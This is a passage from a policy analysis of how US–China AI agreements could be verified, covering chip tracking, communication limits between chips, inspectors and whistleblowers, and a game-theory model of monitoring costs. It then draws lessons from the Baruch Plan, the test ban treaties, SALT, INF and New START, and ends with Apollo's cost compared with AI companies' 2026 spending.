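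Many Chinese buyers would also distrust a tracking device designed in California. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and the company denied there were any. American officials would presumably distrust a Chinese device that reported on Huawei's chips, so the two countries might have to design the device together.

### Telling training from use

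Inspectors can't tell from a chip's location what it is being used for, since many chips can both train and run models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator record every job and show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden one. Inspectors would check the records by rerunning a sample of the jobs.

Repeating a computing job to check it requires the operator's code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit is "a tall order". Measuring electricity use from outside would reveal less, but a government with good engineers could probably disguise one kind of computing work as another.

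They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might let chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with the rest of the world. A group running a model mostly sends out text, whereas groups training a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. A group that writes 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, needs to send 400 kilobytes a second. One full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take almost six days to send over the same connection.

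Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would need only small changes. But this method works only if each group of chips is too small to do much damage alone. At half speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months, so the method could not enforce the MIRI limit by itself. It would work much better for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which one group would take about 50 years to reach.

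Better algorithms could also weaken the check. Engineers are finding ways to train with less communication, and developers now do much of the later training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes. From outside, this kind of training looks a lot like serving customers.

The most ambitious proposal is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It would save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and report only whether they matched. An enclosure would destroy the device if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. That time has passed. No such device is publicly known to have withstood a serious attack by a government, and neither side should rely on one until it has.

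### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, provided they gave inspectors enough access. Inspectors would do the checks that technology can't yet do. Vaynman and Volpe, by contrast, call the obstacles insurmountable. The two pairs mostly agree about the technology, but Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and will open their data centres, while Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse.

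On-site inspectors can check the chips, cables and cameras, and can ask to see a model tested, but the operator might present a harmless model and keep the real one elsewhere. Nvidia's "confidential computing" could help inspectors confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. It lets a chip run only code that both sides have approved, while hiding the data from both. Nvidia already sells this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined government.

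Tests also provide little information about abilities that nobody thought to test for. Bucknall and colleagues warn that visiting inspectors could learn more than operators would like, including details of the hardware, its weaknesses and how the site is protected. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of how to restrict what visitors can see, since it allows observation flights only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution.

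Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology either, and they can reveal things that no instrument would, such as an order to keep a second set of records. Iraq, for example, concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel. A large secret training run would need quite a few engineers who knew what it was for, and any of them could report it.

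Inspectors can't count on insiders to reveal secret work. A government can give that work to a small, loyal team, and staff who expect punishment will say nothing. Since January 2026, California has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but its law covers reports to American authorities. An engineer in either country who took secrets to the other side's inspectors could expect to be prosecuted for espionage. An agreement would have to grant immunity for such reports and probably relocate the whistleblower's family. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed such protections.

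### An agreement that gets harder to check

Even good inspections may become less useful over time. In the model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compute keeps growing during a pause, so inspectors have to work faster and faster to catch cheating in time. Cooperation in his main example eventually breaks down for this reason, and his figures show what the extra monitoring would cost.

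In that example, compute doubles every six months. Each country values keeping the agreement at 2.5 and an open race at 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't catch it in time. If the other does, both return to racing and the cheater gets 1. If *p* is the chance of getting caught in time, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 32%, so monitors need to catch only about one cheat in three for complying to be the better choice.

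At the start of the pause, monitors have 12 months to find a secret programme before the follower catches up with the leader. After two years they have only 5.74 months, so they need roughly twice as much monitoring to keep the same 32% chance of finding it in time. This monitoring reduces the gain of 1.5 that each country gets from cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Months in which to catch a cheat | Cost of monitoring to each country | What cooperation is still worth |
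|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation and racing have equal value at month 18.9. By month 24 cooperation is worth less, so neither country would agree to continue. The date at which cooperation ends is sensitive to how quickly a country can act on a warning. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If both countries do the same safety research during the pause and let inspectors confirm it, keeping the agreement becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

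Gan's inputs are illustrative, and some of his assumptions make agreement look too easy. In his model, monitors never raise a false alarm and everyone believes their findings. Few defence ministries would be content with a system that misses two cheats in three. To catch 90% within 12 months, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either would pay for in the example.

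He also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the monitoring he assumes takes money and staff but reveals no secrets. On his figures, cooperation becomes impossible from the first day if monitoring costs about 74% more than he assumes. The agreement would therefore never start if a government valued the secrets inspectors might carry away at three-quarters of the cost of the inspections.

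One of his assumptions instead shortens the agreement a leader could sign. He counts the follower as winning once it passes the leader's paused model. In his main case, though, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human scientists, at month 39.6, even if it waited out the full three-year pause. A leader that cared only about reaching that level first would have less to fear from a secret programme and could sign a longer agreement.

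A limit on models alone becomes harder to verify every month. That would stop if the two countries also agreed not to add chips, but China has good reason to refuse, and a limit on models alone suits it better.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Most of these checks need years of research, so the two countries might begin by doing some of it together. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety work for the risks of cooperating with a rival: verification, protocols (shared written procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

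| Area | Speeds up AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Lets the rival do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

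Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly write down what both sides already know, though governments sometimes shape international standards to favor their own companies. Joint verification research is a little riskier because a partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Techniques for testing models can also improve them. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, so testers who share such techniques help their rival improve its models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber weapons also draw on secret knowledge of those weapons. Shared computers carry the most risk, because a partner could use them for other purposes or tamper with them.

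These are the judgements of a group of researchers rather than measurements, and they don't cover how much each kind of work would achieve. They still give some reason to doubt the order in which Washington and Beijing are proceeding. Bessent wants the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models, which is among the riskier topics unless they stick to harmless subjects such as a model's tendency to make things up. Negotiating a common definition of an AI incident would be safer, and the incident channel needs one anyway.

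### What each arrangement would have to prove

The incident channel requires the least inspection, because nobody has to count chips. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank's computers, Beijing would need to judge whether the attack was an accident, and it could compare the American explanation with the bank's records. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone, which is to monitor what states do instead of what they possess. The drawback, as they say, is that the damage is done before the monitoring can detect it.

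The American developer's records would be better evidence than a diplomat's assurance, even if the two governments left out anything that revealed a software flaw. A government could forge the records, but they would have to match what the victim had seen.

Verifying a limit on training requires nearly all the checks in Scher and Thiergart's survey, used together. An accurate count of chips is of little use if nobody knows what the chips are doing, and even perfect records from declared sites don't show what happens at undeclared ones. A looser limit can tolerate more verification errors.

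A joint laboratory would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to rule out small secret improvements to the shared model as well as large new projects. Training the model further with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computation in a 10²⁶-operation run, would take only about 630 hidden H100s running for a year.

Goldstein and Salib think the two sides would need to be open only about their best models, but inspectors can't know which models are best without looking at the others. Sharing a laboratory would make inspections less revealing in one respect, because both sides would already know how the base model works. But neither would know how the other's armed forces had adapted it, and those adapted versions would be the most tempting to improve in secret and the ones each military would be least willing to show foreign inspectors.

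### Neutral inspectors and extra leaks

Coe and Vaynman suggest that rivals use a third-party inspector that sees everything but reports only whether each state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, because the rival learns nothing it could use. But both states have to trust the inspectors, and they might not, given that the CIA used United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence.

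Neutral experts on AI may also be scarce. Most people who have run a very large training cluster presumably work or have worked for American or Chinese companies. A Swiss or Singaporean inspectorate could train its own staff, but for some years it would depend on advice from the firms it inspected.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could serve as the neutral inspector. Unlike a human expert, it could examine a rival's model, report a single result and then be erased. Both governments would first have to be certain that it was honest and that neither had tampered with it. If they could establish that about one AI system, they would already have solved much of the problem the agreement was meant to address.

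Bringing in more states can also expose more secrets. Suppose each inspection team has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, independently of the others. With two teams the chance of a leak is about 2%, and with 20 it is 18%. But 20 states could share one small team and accept its verdict, which would keep the risk at 1%. Members with good intelligence services would find this easiest to accept, because they could check some of the verdict themselves.

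Coe and Vaynman note that a state that publishes evidence of cheating may reveal how it got the evidence and so miss the next violation. In a two-state agreement, the United States could stop complying based on a secret source in China. In a larger agreement, it would have to persuade the other members before they cut off China's chip supply, and they would ask to see the proof. A neutral team whose findings members had agreed to accept would be especially useful in a larger agreement, since it could announce a violation without exposing any member's spies.

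### The Biological Weapons Convention

States sometimes give up on verification and sign an agreement anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has about 190 members but no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

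Biological weapons are hard to inspect for the same reasons as AI. Vaynman and Volpe note that some biological agents are microscopic and have both peaceful and military uses, and that a laboratory making vaccines can use much of the same equipment as one making weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol dealt with this by banning only the use of such weapons in war, which everyone would notice. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, but included no way to verify compliance.

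The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. Member states negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets, which is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

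The Biological Weapons Convention has some value. Hardly any government now claims a right to biological weapons, and members that had no wish to build them gave up little by joining. A similar treaty on AI might well persuade a hundred countries that could not build superintelligence to renounce it, but it would do very little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

An unverified ban could even discourage governments from sending warnings through the incident channel. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, because the truth would have revealed that it was breaking the treaty banning biological weapons. A government whose secret model escaped during an unverified halt would have the same reason not to send a warning.

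## What nuclear arms control shows

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements on nuclear weapons despite being enemies for more than forty years. Their record is the best evidence on whether military rivals can limit a dangerous technology, and on which states should negotiate first. It begins with a failure that is also the closest precedent for a shared AI project.

### The Baruch Plan

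In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American officials and scientists proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the materials and plants needed to make such weapons, and its scientists would develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the group wanted the authority to do research as well as policing because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The same reasoning favours a joint AI project over an agency that only inspects.

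The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946, with an added provision that no state could veto the punishment of violators. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. On 31 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority was not enough to adopt the plan, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

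The order of the plan's steps was a serious problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States could have walked away once it had the results. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before deciding whether to play. An AI agreement could have the same problem if China had to declare all its chips first, including smuggled ones, because it would give up one of its few secrets while the United States still had its lead.

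Better sequencing probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little need for concessions. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb (quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

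### The hotline

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments took up a more modest aim: communicating faster in a crisis. Some of the messages that ended the crisis had taken about half a day to send, decode and translate. On 20 June 1963, after roughly six months of talks, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct line. It specified a telegraph cable between Washington and Moscow, a backup radio link, and the teleprinters each side would give the other. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly. The line opened on 30 August.

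The US–Chinese incident channel still lacks most of these details, at least in public. The US–Soviet hotline let each side explain its actions during a crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas some AI safety methods make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

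### Eleven days in Moscow

A small number of parties does not guarantee a quick agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to ban nuclear tests, but they had first negotiated alone in Geneva from October 1958 until early 1962 without producing a treaty.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The American and Chinese governments have not announced any comparable joint study of how to detect secret AI training.

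Scientists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year and later decided that eight to ten would be enough. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev offered only two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It prevented agreement even though the two sides were only a few visits a year apart.

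Misunderstanding made matters worse. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes two informal conversations held without an interpreter. Afterward, the Soviet side believed that the American negotiator would accept two to four inspections, but he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

In March 1962 the talks moved to a committee of 18 nations, which also failed to reach an agreement. The original three powers met again in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and Khrushchev immediately ruled out inspections. The negotiators turned to a draft that the United States and Britain had written the previous August, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Governments could detect the prohibited tests from outside Soviet territory, so inspectors did not need to enter it. The three powers initialled the text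 on 25 July.

The small number of governments can't explain the success, because the same three had failed for more than three years. The narrower ban removed the main obstacle, and relations had improved since the Cuban crisis. But the narrower ban also achieved less. Burr and Montford credit it with ending the superpowers' radioactive fallout, but add that it made underground tests routine and so helped both sides develop new weapons. A limit on AI that covered only large, visible training runs could similarly push developers towards methods that are harder to detect.

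The treaty was then open to every state, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* counts 116 signatories. Each of the three founders kept a veto over amendments, because Article II requires approval from a majority of members, including all three founders. In 1991 many members wanted to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States opposed the change and could block it alone. MIRI's draft AI treaty would give the United States and China a similar veto, and the test ban precedent suggests that founders may keep such a power for decades.

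China and France refused to sign the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy wanted the treaty partly to stop China from getting the bomb, and his envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev hoped to isolate Beijing. Kennedy had Harriman find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Although the leading powers had agreed to the treaty and most of the world backed it, it did not stop China, the outsider that worried them most, from testing its first bomb in October 1964.

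### Two matching drafts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best example of two powers agreeing first and others joining later. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, began sounding out allies in December 1962 about a ban on transferring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed separate drafts in 1965 but disagreed over a proposed NATO nuclear force that might have given West Germany some control over the weapons. After the United States dropped that idea, the two governments submitted matching drafts to the 18-nation disarmament committee in August 1967.

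The other members could still change the text. The two powers left the article on inspections blank in their first matching drafts and filled it in later. States without nuclear weapons also won a commitment to negotiate on disarmament and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. It now has about 190 members.

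The NPT required very little of its two main drafters, which made it much easier for them to agree. They kept their weapons, and the treaty mainly restrained everyone else. A US–Chinese ban on other countries' frontier models might be equally easy to draft, but it would do nothing to slow the two leaders. The NPT is still an encouraging precedent for people who want the United States and China to draft an AI agreement and then invite others to join, although China and France did not join the NPT until 1992.

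### Counting from space

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear forces by treaty in 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side to two missile-defense sites, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. The talks also produced a second agreement, usually called SALT I, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

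Neither agreement allowed on-site inspections. Each side relied on "national technical means", mainly its own satellites, to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately hide what they were meant to detect. Secrecy had blocked a full test ban, but it mattered less once satellites could photograph missile silos without the other side's permission.

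SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads on each missile. In the following decade, both sides fitted several warheads to many of their missiles and added thousands in all. The AI equivalent would be an agreement that limited the number of data centres but did not account for improvements in algorithms.

SALT I also let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, since the United States led in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Rivals can therefore accept unequal limits if each is ahead in something. Congress objected to the unequal limits and called for equal ones in future treaties. An American president who let China have more of anything related to AI would probably face the same objection.

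### Inspectors at the factory gate

Soviet leaders accepted regular inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. The talks had begun in 1981, stopped when the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, and resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

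Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the five after that, for a total of 185. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at a missile plant in the other country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the American inspectors measured missile stages as they left and could X-ray some of them. This let them tell permitted missiles from banned ones without taking them apart. Nobody yet has an equally reliable way to tell a permitted AI training run from a banned one.

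The United States and the Soviet Union also tested verification methods together. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions, and the treaty remained unratified. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

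Bucknall and colleagues take this as a precedent for joint research on verifying AI agreements. It seems a good precedent because the experiment dealt with a specific technical dispute and neither side had to reveal how its bombs worked. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test rival ways of measuring a training run on a harmless model in each country. In 1988, though, the governments had already signed a treaty and wanted to bring it into force. Joint research alone might not give the United States and China a reason to sign one.

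The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles.

### After New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, about a year after agreeing to negotiate. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

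Verification ended before the limits did. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. With inspectors in Russia, the United States could have made a more definite assessment.

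New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification. Washington never answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The Trump administration wanted an agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate", according to *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (IBC World News, 2026). On AI, by contrast, the same administration prefers to deal with China alone.

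American officials were meeting Russian and Chinese officials in Geneva in February 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg (2026), but the three governments disagree about who should be bound. Russia says a more ambitious agreement must take account of British and French weapons, Fakti.bg reports. China says the two largest powers should first cut their arsenals substantially. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Each position has some logic, but each lets a government postpone its own limits until another government accepts some.

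Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November. They met for 80 minutes, repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". The three countries had made the same statement with Britain and France in 2022, and the five have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. As of December, those negotiations were not under way.

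China's position on nuclear weapons is a bad sign for limits on AI. China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear forces while it was far behind, and it has about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States. By the same logic, China would ask the United States to cut first.

### What made agreement possible

Agreement often followed a crisis, as the hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, but other crises set negotiations back. In the spring of 1960 the three powers were close to a wider test ban, with a pause on small underground tests, and might have settled it at a summit in Paris that May. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The Geneva talks continued, but the chance of an agreement at the summit was gone. The three powers had also informally paused all tests since late 1958, without inspections. That pause collapsed in September 1961, during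 a confrontation over Berlin. Within days Kennedy ordered new underground tests, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Cuban crisis may have helped because both leaders came away afraid of the same thing. A serious AI accident might help negotiations if both governments feared a repeat, but it could wreck them if either suspected an attack.

Rough equality also helped. The Baruch Plan failed when only the United States had the bomb, while SALT I came after the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles. The two countries did agree to a test ban in 1963, when the United States had, by later estimates, around six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, a wider gap than the one in AI compute today. That agreement was possible because it left both countries free to keep building weapons. The United States and China may therefore be able to agree on narrow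 rules now, but a cap on models or chips would probably have to wait until China has narrowed the gap.

New ways to verify compliance did the most to expand what nuclear treaties could cover. Satellites made it possible to limit launchers, and on-site inspections let the INF Treaty ban a whole class of missiles.

None of the treaties merged the American and Soviet weapons programmes. At their most cooperative, the two countries shared a lock, a telegraph line and some measurements. Supporters of a joint US–Chinese laboratory want the kind of merger that nuclear rivals proposed once, in 1946, but never tried.

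### What commitment looked like

| Agreement | Who settled the text | Length of talks | On-site inspections | US Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | US and USSR | About six months | None | None needed |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | US, USSR and Britain | Nearly five years | None | 80–19 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | US and USSR, then 18-nation committee | About three years | By international inspectors, in states without nuclear weapons | 83–15 |
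| ABM Treaty (1972) | US and USSR | Two and a half years | None | 88–2 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US and USSR | Six years, with a break | Up to 20 a year by each side at first | 93–5 |
| New START (2010) | US and Russia | About a year | Up to 18 a year by each side | 71–26 |

Arms control work continued after the agreements were signed. The 1972 agreements created a permanent commission that met at least twice a year to deal with complaints about compliance, and later treaties set up similar bodies. The State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides together under New START, and more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of weapons. The US–Chinese dialogue on AI has no permanent delegation, and its working sessions so far have totaled at most a few weeks.

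New START's quick negotiation is a poor guide to how long a first AI treaty would take. Its negotiators could draw on two decades of experience with inspections and a mostly established technical vocabulary, whereas American and Chinese officials don't yet agree on whether to call the technology AI.

A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of US senators. Kennedy included several senators in the delegation he sent to Moscow to sign the test ban, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had opposed a wider ban, supported it on conditions that included continued underground testing. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for New START. To win votes for an AI treaty, a president might have to promise more spending on military models, which would weaken the treaty. Trump could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, as Kennedy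 did for the hotline, but a later president could drop it just as easily.

### Warheads and models

Nuclear arms control relied on weapons being physical objects. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can watch workers cut up a missile. But a government could delete an AI model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Chips are a closer equivalent to missiles or uranium than models are, but limiting chips also affects every civilian use of them.

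Goldstein and Salib think New START is a poor model for AI, partly because warheads have almost no civilian use. The Baruch Plan is closer in this respect, because its supporters expected great benefits from atomic energy and therefore rejected a simple ban. Joint ownership of AI would also be easier in one way than joint ownership of the bomb would have been in 1946. Washington had only a few bombs to share then, but Goldstein and Salib note that anyone can copy a model at no cost.

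Governments also owned nuclear weapons and paid for the research. A president could order the air force to retire a missile, but would need a law, a contract or a court to stop a company from training a model. Governments can still restrict chips, electricity and large training runs, so Zaidi and Dafoe seem to go too far in expecting private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

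Perhaps the most important difference Zaidi and Dafoe list is how much each side gains from having more. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a cap. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If they are right, each side would always have a reason to want more, which would put constant pressure on any cap. But the usefulness of more capable AI may have a limit if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence.

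The danger was also easier to see in 1946, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The case for the worst risks from AI is still partly theoretical. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers at least know more about each other and have more compatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. That advantage looks smaller after five more years of export controls and disputes over Taiwan.

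Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the Baruch Plan because it shows that a frightened government can adopt a radical idea as official policy. But they warn that support for such ideas may be shallow. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him, and Baruch's team wanted international control only if the United States had to give up little. They abandoned the idea when the Soviet Union rejected their terms.

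## What Apollo and joint spaceflight show about money and commitment

Spaceflight is better evidence than nuclear arms control of what it takes to build something large, alone or with a rival, because arms control was mostly about what states agreed not to build. Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969, shows how much money and labour one state can mobilise to win a race. The later joint flights show that the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to work together only in limited ways until the Cold War had ended.

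### What Apollo cost

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars (The Planetary Society, *How much did the Apollo program cost?*). Including the robotic lunar probes and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised for the Moon missions, the total rises to $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars. *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* (Dreier, 2020) gives NASA's official figure as $25.4 billion, so there is little dispute about the original sum. The modern equivalent is less certain because it depends on the price index, and The Planetary Society uses one that NASA designed for aerospace projects.

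Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before anyone walked on the Moon, because the hardest engineering had to come first. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) finds that funding rose tenfold in the first few years and peaked at roughly $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation. NASA's staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) puts the whole workforce behind the landing at 400,000, most of whom worked for contractors. NASA took roughly 4.4% of all federal spending in 1966, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)*. Its share in 2026 was 0.36%.

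Congress paid for Apollo without much public enthusiasm. Polls in the 1960s mostly found that a majority of Americans did not think the landing was worth its cost, although opinion briefly improved in July 1969. Public opinion has since become more favorable. CBS News' *Apollo 11* cites a Gallup poll from the 50th anniversary in which solid majorities wanted to maintain or increase NASA's budget. But support in Washington fell once the United States had won the race to the Moon. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and its 1973 budget proposal said that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money.

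### Apollo's budget and the AI companies' budgets

NASA received 4.4% of US federal spending in 1966. The same share for AI would have been about $326 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, when federal spending reached $7.40 trillion, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). It would have been about $308 billion the year before, when spending was $7.01 trillion.

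Four American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, together expect to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as Apollo cost in 13 years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their October forecasts and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for the year, somewhat above the Carnegie Endowment's earlier estimate of $670 billion. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, about two-thirds of Apollo's total cost.

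Some of this money goes to warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services rather than AI. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), citing The New York Times, says only that most of it goes to AI. Even if "most" means just over half, the AI part is more than $360 billion, which is enough to settle the comparison.

The 4.4% also overstates Apollo in two ways. It covers all of NASA, but Apollo and its related projects took about 57% of the agency's spending between 1960 and 1973. And the federal government is a larger part of the economy now than it was in 1966, when NASA's budget was about 0.7% of GDP. The Treasury's deficit figures imply a GDP of about $32 trillion for 2026. The table compares four ways of scaling the effort to 2026, using $730 billion for the companies.

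| Way of scaling the effort to 2026 | Equivalent per year | Companies' spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's peak share of federal spending (4.4%) | $326 billion | 2.2 |
| NASA's peak share of GDP (about 0.7%) | $225 billion | 3.2 |
| Apollo and related projects, at 57% of NASA's peak share of federal spending | $185 billion | 3.9 |
| Apollo's peak year, adjusted only for inflation | $42 billion | 17 |

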